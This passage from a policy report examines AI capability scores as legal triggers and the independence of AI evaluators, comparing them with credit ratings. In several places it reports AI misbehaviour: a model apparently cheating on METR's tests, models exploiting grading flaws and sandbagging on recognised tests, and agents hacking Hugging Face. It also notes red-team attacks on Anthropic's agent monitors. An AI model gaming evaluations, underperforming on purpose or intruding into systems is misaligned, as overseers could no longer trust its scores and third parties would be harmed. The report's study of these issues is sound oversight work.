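2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on how much text it can process.
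4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time humans needed.

The curve has this form, where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

A more able model has a higher α. The other constant, β, sets how sharply success falls each time the task doubles in length. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α ÷ β). If α is 3 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2^5, or 32 minutes. The same model's 80% horizon would be about 6.5 minutes.

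GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model can work alone for two hours.

The level of reliability a law should use depends on the danger. Someone who wants to break into a computer system may be able to try many times, and a model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An operator who lets a model run a power plant needs it to succeed almost every time. According to METR (2026), measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%,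 and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Published estimates of AI time horizons have wide confidence intervals. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people at least 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

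Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Hours are easier to understand than index points, but equal multiples of time don't represent equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. If a law set tiers at 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours, each ten times the last, a model could therefore move from the first tier to the second with much less improvement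 than it would need to move from the second to the third.

### Sources of error

For 29% of METR's tasks, an expert supplied the human time because too few people succeeded or their times were otherwise unusable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could become 5 or 28 hours. But the horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The scores are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of a particular model's capability, which a legal threshold depends on.

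Elicitation is another source of error. A model can score below its true ability if the evaluator's prompts, tools and computing budget don't bring out what it can do. METR adjusts its setup on a small set of practice tasks before the main test. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the ECI uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across different settings. Taking the maximum helps avoid underestimates, but it also means that random error inflates scores, as it does when an issuer publishes the best of several ratings. The inflation is larger for models tested in more settings. Epoch AI lists infrastructure for comparing benchmark scores on equal terms as work still to be done.

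Test questions can also leak into the data that developers use to train models, so that a model remembers answers instead of working them out. Suppose leaked questions raise a model's WeirdML score from 59% to 69%. The ability implied by that test would rise from 150 to about 155, and this increase is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect on the full index would be smaller because other benchmarks would not show the same gain. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a competing index, has given more weight to private tests to prevent this kind of gaming. Models can also exploit flaws in how a task is marked, and METR's staff review suspicious runs to look for this. METR said in June 2026 that it couldn't produce a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert attributes to cheating by the model. A law based on scores would need a rule for models that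 an evaluator tries but fails to score.

A test is saturated when models get nearly everything right, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. Such scores are hard to use because, under the ECI formula, small differences near 100% imply large differences in ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a rise from 50% to 51% implies 0.2 points of additional ability, while a rise from 98% to 99% implies more than 3. A few badly written questions could account for the rise from 98% to 99%. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, October 2026).

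Scores also go out of date because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

An evaluator can change a score even when the model stays the same. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31 and replaced its testing software. When it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, every one changed somewhat. In March it corrected a statistical mistake. Epoch has published scores of both 164 and 166 for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis held back changes to its index to keep it stable during major model launches, then made an early update in September because AI was advancing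 so quickly. These choices are reasonable for a research project, but if legal duties depended on the score, the timing of an update could move a company into another tier.

The same method can produce two incompatible scales. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of unofficial notes, Anthropic runs its own version of the ECI with many internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

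### General ability and specific dangers

A law meant to prevent cyberattacks or the misuse of biology needs a measure of those specific abilities, and a general score can rank models differently. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, with a score of 170 in mathematics, but it scores 164 in software engineering, compared with 167 for Fable. If hacking ability followed software engineering more closely than mathematics, a law that used the general index would rank the two models in the wrong order.

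The benchmarks in the ECI cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and tasks that require a model to act over many steps. METR's time horizon covers software-related work, including cybersecurity. Neither directly measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. General ability is still useful evidence, because a model that is poor at everything is unlikely to be dangerous in any one area, but a specialized biology model could be dangerous despite a low general score. Epoch now publishes a separate index for cybersecurity. On that index, the best downloadable model is about as capable as the best restricted models were six or seven months earlier. A law could use narrow scores like this one, but they rest on fewer tests and so have more random error.

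### What current rules use as triggers

Most current rules avoid these problems by using figures that can be obtained without testing a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026).

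The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a capability trigger. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators should evaluate with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. A model that crosses the act's compute threshold is only presumed to have them. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII that include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the size of its training data and how many people and businesses use it. The Commission can update the compute threshold and add benchmarks without a new act of parliament, so it may already have the power to give a particular test more legal weight.

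Companies' own safety policies refer to capability more directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of dangerous ability that require stronger security or limits on release. But the developers decide for themselves whether a model has reached a level. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that this is fast but lacks independent verification. None of the laws described here imposes duties on the basis of a named outside evaluator's score alone.

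### The case for and against replacing compute

Compute has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, so duties can apply before a dangerous model exists, whereas an evaluator can only score a trained model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the usual case for regulating compute: large training runs need visible infrastructure, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations are countable. A developer also can't shop for an evaluator who will produce a more favorable count. But developers report the figures themselves, and no government has an independent technical way to check them.

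A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve and training runs grow. The size of the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, a 64-fold increase in three years, so the threshold soon covers models that are far from the frontier. It can also miss capable models, because a developer can fine-tune or expand an existing model, or let a smaller one spend longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The second model would be well below both the European and Californian thresholds.

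A capability score would catch such a model if someone tested it. Better algorithms alone don't make the score obsolete, because a dangerous ability remains dangerous when it takes less compute to produce, although the right threshold would still change as defenses improve. But the score is noisy, depends on an evaluator's choices and needs frequent new tests. Bommasani and colleagues consider thresholds of any kind imperfect but necessary, and recommend that lawmakers be able to change both the metric and the threshold value.

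Toh and Jain propose using both compute and benchmarks. Compute would set a minimum tier, benchmarks would add detail, and tests for specific dangers would carry the most weight in deciding whether a model belongs in the top tier. An independent body would certify the result. A model whose developer had not yet shown that it was safe could be placed one tier higher until it did, which would remove the reward for avoiding evaluation. Besides capability, they would judge a model on its autonomy, field of use and safety record, and assign the highest tier that any of the four measures indicated. This rule is cautious, but each added measure is another chance to place a model too high. If each measure had a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a higher tier, and the errors were independent, about 19% of the models that belonged in a lower tier would be placed too high.

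Using training compute to decide which models need testing, and capability scores to decide their tier, would keep the main advantage of each. A dangerous model trained with little compute would still go untested unless the regulator could also order tests of models below the compute threshold.

### How often a model near the line lands in the wrong tier

Suppose, as an invented example, that heavier duties begin at an ECI score of 160. Suppose also that an evaluator's random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that 90% of measurements fall within 3.3 points of the truth. The table shows how often a model that belongs in the higher tier would score below 160. The last column assumes that weak elicitation also lowers every score by 2 points.

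| True score | Wrongly placed in the lower tier, random error only | Wrongly placed, with weak elicitation too |
|---|---|---|
| 161 | 31% | 69% |
| 162 | 16% | 50% |
| 163 | 7% | 31% |
| 164 | 2% | 16% |
| 166 | 0.1% | 2% |

The overall error rate depends on how many models are near the line. If true scores were spread evenly from 150 to 170, random error alone would put about 8% of models in the wrong tier. The rate would be higher if the line fell within the cluster of leading models, or if developers aimed to score just below it.

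More testing reduces random error but not a bias that all the tests share. Averaging four independent measurements would halve the standard deviation to 1 point. The chance of misplacing a model at 161 would then fall from 31% to 16% if there were no elicitation problem, but rise from 69% to 84% if there were, because the average would tend to be closer to the biased score.

A regulator more worried about missing dangerous models than about burdening safe ones could lower the trigger. With a single unbiased measurement, a trigger of 156.7 would catch 95% of models whose true score was exactly 160. But a model with a true score of 158, which doesn't need the heavier duties, would get them 74% of the time instead of 16%.

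The problem is worse with METR's published intervals. If duties began at a 16-hour horizon, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, would fall in the lower tier, but its interval extends to 66 hours. If the error above the estimate follows a bell curve when measured in doublings, its true horizon has roughly a 37% chance of exceeding 16 hours. The new, longer tasks should help with models of this level, but future models may become too capable for those tasks to measure well too.

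### What would correspond to a default

Bank supervisors can check an agency's grades against the share of borrowers that later default. A regulator using a capability score would have to check both whether the score predicts what a model can do outside the test and whether that ability predicts harm.

The first check is fairly quick, because an evaluator can give models new tasks and compare the results with the scores. Nguyen and Fithian similarly judged their statistical models by how well they predicted results that had been held back. Real work is a harder check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's staff likewise found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful, according to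 Newsroom America. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on open-ended work, but the scores may still rank models correctly, since models with lower scores might have done even worse.

Harm is much harder to use as a check. One possible measure is the number of reported software vulnerabilities, which rose sharply after Claude Mythos arrived, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing is consistent with models that have high cybersecurity scores making a practical difference. But reporting a vulnerability lets someone fix it, so the increase may reflect better defense rather than more attacks, and a worldwide count can't be reliably attributed to particular models.

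Reports of serious incidents would be closer to defaults. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a reporting system for them, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and consequential. There would still be too few models for the kind of statistics Basel uses. Suppose each of 20 models in the higher tier has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, and each of 20 models in the lower tier has a 1% chance. The higher tier would have more incidents than the lower tier in only 57% of years, even though each of its models is five times as likely to cause one. Waiting for more data would be difficult because companies replace models quickly and evaluators replace their tests.

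Using capability scores to set legal duties could also make the scores harder to check, a problem bank supervisors mostly don't have with credit ratings. A bank's capital requirement applies to the lender, so it does little to stop a risky borrower from defaulting, and the default shows whether the grade was right. Duties in an AI law would apply to the developer of the scored model. If those duties worked, models with high scores would cause fewer incidents, and the scores would appear to be poor predictors of danger. A regulator would have to estimate what would have happened without the duties.

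Controlled trials could provide evidence sooner. A regulator could have security specialists attack a copy of a real network, some with a model's help and some without, and compare how far each group got. If models with higher cybersecurity scores consistently helped attackers more, the regulator would have better grounds for a threshold. The trials would measure how much a model adds to an attacker's ability, but not how many people would use it to attack or how well real defenders would respond.

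## Who pays, selects and approves AI evaluators

Most organizations able to run such tests and trials rely on AI developers in some way. As of late 2026, there are three kinds of evaluator. Nonprofits such as METR and Epoch AI are funded mainly by donations and grants. Companies sell evaluations, rankings or audits, sometimes to the developers they assess. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office, are publicly funded.

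AI evaluators' funding sources overlap. METR lists among its supporters the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organization TED), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems. It has never accepted money from AI companies. Arena, the company behind the ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena, has raised venture capital and sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks.

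Credit rating agencies depended on issuers mostly for fees. An AI evaluator can also depend on a developer for free computing credits, access to unreleased models, staff, or future jobs.

### Fees

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. All Global News' *AI Benchmarking Group Under Fire for OpenAI Funding Disclosure Delay* reports that Epoch published the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning the funding, and disclosed it only on December 20. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a record score on the test, the same day. Epoch later explained that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

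The payment also gave OpenAI access to most of the problems and their solutions, so its models could have learned the answers in training. Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on them, and Epoch withheld some problems from OpenAI. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, compared with the more than 25% that OpenAI had announced. Epoch was therefore willing to publish a result that embarrassed a client, though the result doesn't prove OpenAI's figure wrong, because the two tests used different model versions and computing budgets.

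An auditor whose only clients were six equally large developers would get about 17% of its revenue from each, well above the Basel Committee's 10% disclosure threshold for rating agencies.

### Free computing credits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It needed the credits because the evidence included more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three investigators to read. They therefore delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

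The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a short news notice, adds that METR used a model from the same family as the models in the attack. OpenAI therefore supplied both the evidence and a tool for analyzing it. If that family of models tends to overlook a certain kind of misconduct, the investigators could have missed it too.

Credits give an evaluator less reason to please a developer than fees do, because it can't pay salaries with them. But they are hard to replace. A nonprofit that ran ten investigations of this size a year would need $4 million to buy the computing at the same prices. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has also written that several developers give the group free access for its general research, even when it isn't evaluating their models. A dispute over one report could interrupt that research too.

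Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, judge an evaluator's control of a resource by whether the provider can take it back. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for its duration, but a developer's credits as only partly so.

### Access to unreleased models and private records

Anyone can test a public model, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to see a model before release or to examine an incident inside the company. The Hugging Face investigation shows what a developer can ask for in return.

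- OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. Its own inquiry and its planned fixes were outside the scope, as were earlier incidents during training.
- METR's team worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than a hundred.
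- METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, and could state whether the redactions hid anything important. It stated that they did not, except where the report noted otherwise.

OpenAI did give the team over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and when METR complained that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and provided more.

METR also wrote in a footnote to the report that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions. A rating agency that feared losing an arranger's business was in a similar position. METR had no fee at stake, so refusing payment does not remove every reason for an evaluator to be lenient.

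A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI rather than METR for the terms. The commenter wanted a neutral body with the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has to American plane crashes, and a law to compel that access after serious incidents if companies won't grant it. Compulsory access would weaken the incentive METR described, because a developer couldn't respond to criticism by withdrawing access.

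Government institutes have a similar problem, despite their public funding. Adan and colleagues studied three joint testing exercises by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute at first labeled data and later designed tasks on fraud and phishing, but published documents don't show that it ran a model itself. Among twelve African evaluation projects, those that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding and model access were at most partially independent. The sample is small and comes from published documents, which may leave out informal arrangements, but it suggests that public funding alone doesn't enable an institute to repeat a test whenever it wants.

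### Staff who move between developers and evaluators

Evaluators recruit from the companies they assess because few other people have the skills. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, also worked at OpenAI. Former employees know where a company's weak points are likely to be, which can make them better critics. The greater worry is that evaluators who hope to work for a developer will avoid offending it. The pay at AI companies makes this more likely. Barnes mentioned their "skyrocketing" salaries as a constraint on METR's recruiting.

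METR cannot accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or donations made at their direction. This tightened an earlier policy, under which Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half of its funding.

### Criticism that evaluators have published anyway

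METR has repeatedly published findings that its hosts might have preferred to keep quiet. In March 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. In October it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. Partly because of examples missing from the public version, it also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

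Anthropic kept working with METR after the March findings, so criticism does not automatically end a relationship. This is good evidence against the strongest suspicion, that evaluators with free credits and privileged access only produce praise. But it doesn't show what METR would have written with guaranteed access, which METR's own footnote suggests might have been somewhat different. The episodes also come mostly from one nonprofit that takes no fees, so they are little evidence of how a company that needs the developer's next contract would behave.

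Researchers could measure a rating agency's conflict of interest more easily once they could compare its grades with the results of its own model. A similar test for AI evaluators would compare the first draft of a report with the version published after the developer's review. METR describes redactions, which is a step toward this, but outsiders still can't see the draft.

### Selective publication on Chatbot Arena

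Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two answers from unnamed AI models, and the votes produce a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. A few large developers could test many versions and publish only the one they chose, while most competitors tested few. If all 27 variants had been equally good, with independent errors, the best score would have been about two standard deviations too high by luck. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but a large number of unpublished tests would be a concern regardless of who counted them.

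The operator, then called LMArena, replied that the study contained errors and that its policy on testing unreleased models was public. It argued that any developer could submit more models, so one that submitted fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public couldn't try.

This answers part of the criticism. If the released model collects new votes, a lucky score will move toward the model's true score. But new votes don't remove the advantage of having had 27 chances to find a style that voters like, and voters may like a style for reasons unrelated to ability. The defense also assumes that the ranked model is the one the public gets. In April 2025 the Llama 4 entry near the top was an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that Meta had not released. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The released version later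 ranked far lower.

Keeping test questions secret can help against gaming, but not always. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. Each month the developers decide where to invest, and the evaluator publishes scores. When the evaluator kept its questions and their weights private, scores moved closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few.

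The study also simulated evaluator capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve the developers it depends on. The results did not match Dave and colleagues' initial hypothesis, which is a reason not to assume that dependence always leads to capture. But the results are too weak to show that real evaluators are safe from capture. Language models made the organizations' decisions in only a few runs, and simple rules made them in the rest. The researchers set the customers' needs by hand and describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses.

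### How evaluators are gaining official roles

Governments began to give AI evaluators a formal role in 2026. Under most of the new rules, evaluators audit a company's compliance rather than score its models.

| Measure | Key date | What the outsider does | Who chooses the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Checks each year whether a large developer complied with the act | The developer |
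| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Assesses the risks of an AI system or model | Whoever wants an assessment; nobody has to get one |
| California AB 1405 | Registration from January 2029 | Audits internal controls needed to comply with state law | The auditor's client |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026 | Audits the company | The company |

Illinois has the only state law that makes developers hire an auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Failing to get an audit can bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after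 that. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

The Illinois audit addresses capability only indirectly. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to write a safety framework. The framework describes the thresholds, which may have several tiers, that the developer uses to decide whether a model's abilities could be catastrophic. The developer therefore sets the thresholds and the auditor checks whether it kept to them, so a developer with lenient thresholds could pass.

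California's SB 813 comes closer to creating a recognized agency. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their proposed benchmarks and methods, and the state can suspend or end a designation for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. The law requires the agency to say publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. Investors relied on credit ratings despite a similar disclaimer that the SEC attaches to its registration of rating agencies.

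Earlier versions of the bill would have given developers much more legal protection for an evaluator's approval. One would have let a developer defend itself against a lawsuit by showing that an approved organization had certified its model. A later one would have had the court presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either version would have made the certificate a regulatory license. The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so an audit still has some legal value, but a court can consider how good it was.

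AB 1405, the companion to SB 813, creates a public register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from selling audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Lawmakers narrowed the scope of these audits. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that an earlier version of SB 813 also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which could have included tests of what a model can do.

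Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California bills on September 9, 2026. OpenAI welcomed them but would prefer a federal requirement, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told the same outlet that she expects them to lead to "more required or expected audits".

Under a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards.

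Three proposals in Congress would rely more on the government's own judgment. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to licensing. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Government evaluators wouldn't need developers' fees or goodwill, but they would still need skilled staff and might face political pressure.

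### What the independence rules cover

California and Illinois both allow the company under review to pay the evaluator. California's SB 813 allows payment at market rates, and both it and the earlier Illinois text prohibit fees that depend on the result. That ban removes the direct reward for a favorable finding, but a developer can still dismiss a critical auditor and hire a more lenient one the following year.

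The Illinois text also bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other. It gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. METR would have been in a much stronger position in the Hugging Face case with that right of access. But the auditor's job under the act is to check compliance, so a capability evaluator wouldn't have the same right.

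CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill's limits on staff movement were weakened before it became law. An early version banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted law only stops individuals from seeking or negotiating such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. The law does bar an audit firm from assigning anyone who had material responsibility for the audited work at the company within the past 12 months, since that person could excuse their own past work. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.

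AB 1405 doesn't specifically address free computing credits. It bans an auditor from working for a company if a financial or business interest "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence, and the state would have to decide whether $400,000 of credits counts. A strict reading could exclude the nonprofits that accept credits but refuse fees, even though auditors who charge market rates would qualify because the law expressly permits reasonable pay. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to provide the computing that an evaluation needs, so that providing it would no longer be a favor.

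Evaluators have also written a standard of their own. AEF-1, which a group called the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators need:

- technical access, at least the freedom to put their own questions to the model and ideally a view of its inner workings
- enough computing to explore and repeat tests
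- enough time to be thorough
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

It also covers pay that depends on the outcome and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. The Hugging Face investigation would do well on computing and reasonably well on access. It would do worse on control, because OpenAI set the scope and could redact the text.

Adan and colleagues object that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has sufficient access. The standard can show that a particular evaluation met the conditions, but not whether other evaluators could have got the same terms, or whether the same evaluator will get them again next year. A regulator that relied on regular scores would need to know both. If the regulator accepted only evaluators who already met the standard, it could also entrench the few whom developers now invite, much as the SEC's list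 protected three rating agencies from competitors.

### Pooled funding and assigned auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that AI companies pay for audits without choosing their auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the companies to support them, and assign an auditor to each audit. The clearinghouse resembles the board in Senator Franken's amendment but adds pooled funding, as in the Gujarat experiment. A new auditor could also get work without first persuading a developer to hire it.

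The pool's weak point is that companies could choose whether to join. Suppose six developers each contribute $5 million to a $30 million pool. If two leave because they dislike their auditors, the other four must pay $7.5 million each to keep the pool the same size, which gives them a reason to leave too. A developer that could leave would also regain some of the power over auditors that assigning them was supposed to remove. A compulsory levy would fix this. Illinois has a small precedent, since its act lets the state charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, though the state doesn't use that money to pay auditors.

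The Federation of American Scientists argues that private auditors should do the testing under federal oversight because recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But that loss of independence could also compromise the oversight, since an agency exposed to political pressure could pass it on to auditors through accreditation and assignments.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The government would give final approval to its standards. They also want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Many of them work for organizations that carry out or promote AI assessments, so they may benefit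 from the market they want to create, but their proposals on payment and cooling-off periods would restrict those organizations.

The Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that any of this will be enough without clear agreement on what evaluators should measure. Its overview, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), describes reliable evaluations as notoriously difficult to build and notes that there is little agreement about the main risks. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. The law would have been just as narrow if a clearinghouse had assigned honest, well-paid auditors to all of those employers.

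## Where the comparison between ratings and capability scores holds and fails

The fear that capability scores would go wrong as credit ratings did rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The law attaches costs to a score.
2. The scored party influences who scores it, or on what terms.
3. Outsiders cannot readily check the result.

If all three conditions hold, scores should drift in the scored party's favor. They held for mortgage securities before 2008, when arrangers needed AAA grades, chose the agencies and sold bonds whose quality took years to become clear. Company ratings were much more reliable. They also had legal force, but a single company had little power over an agency, and investors could compare grades with published accounts and a long record of defaults.

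### Testing the premises on AI

No law yet attaches duties to an outside evaluator's score alone, so the legal burden is still hypothetical. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) describes a score that could trigger the heavier duties of the EU's AI Act. It combines results from general benchmarks in knowledge, science, mathematics and coding, weighted using a statistical method that looks for the common pattern in models' results. The enforcement authority would choose a reference model to set the threshold, and experts would update the method every six months. The plan also includes measures against companies that deliberately lower their models' scores, so its designers expected developers to want low scores.

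The more burdensome the duties tied to capability scores, the more strongly developers would want favorable scores. In the model by Opp, Opp and Harris, a rating agency stops checking only when the legal advantage of a high grade is large enough. By the same logic, a duty to publish a safety plan should distort scores less than a duty to delay a release by three months. This is an inference from a model of credit ratings, and nobody has measured the effect for AI.

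Developers already have considerable influence over private evaluations. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can shape the timing, scope and publication of these evaluations, which usually run under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. According to research reviewed by Adan and colleagues, people who probe models without permission risk legal threats or loss of access.

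A developer can also make a strong model look weak more easily than a weak company can make itself look strong, for example by training the model to fail certain questions. An evaluator could then report a low score in good faith. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that leading models sometimes underperform on tests they recognize, which researchers call sandbagging.

Some supporters of outside evaluation want evaluators to compete. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition among rating agencies let arrangers pick the most lenient one, and the agencies faced consequences for their mistakes years later, if at all. Freedman's proposal therefore depends on holding verifiers accountable, which is difficult when the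 outcomes that matter are rare.

Outsiders can check a score only if they can use the model. Anyone can repeat a benchmark on a public model, so a false result may not last long, but repeating one on an unreleased model requires the developer's help. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that regulators make companies share the necessary information and let verifiers report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. A tier law could go further and put a model with that finding in the upper tier. American bank rules similarly apply a 1,250% risk weight to a securitization when the bank lacks the data on it.

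Overall, the comparison with credit ratings is strongest when an evaluator privately tests an unreleased model for a dangerous ability, and weakest when many groups run the same general benchmark on a public model.

### Low scores for regulators, high scores for customers

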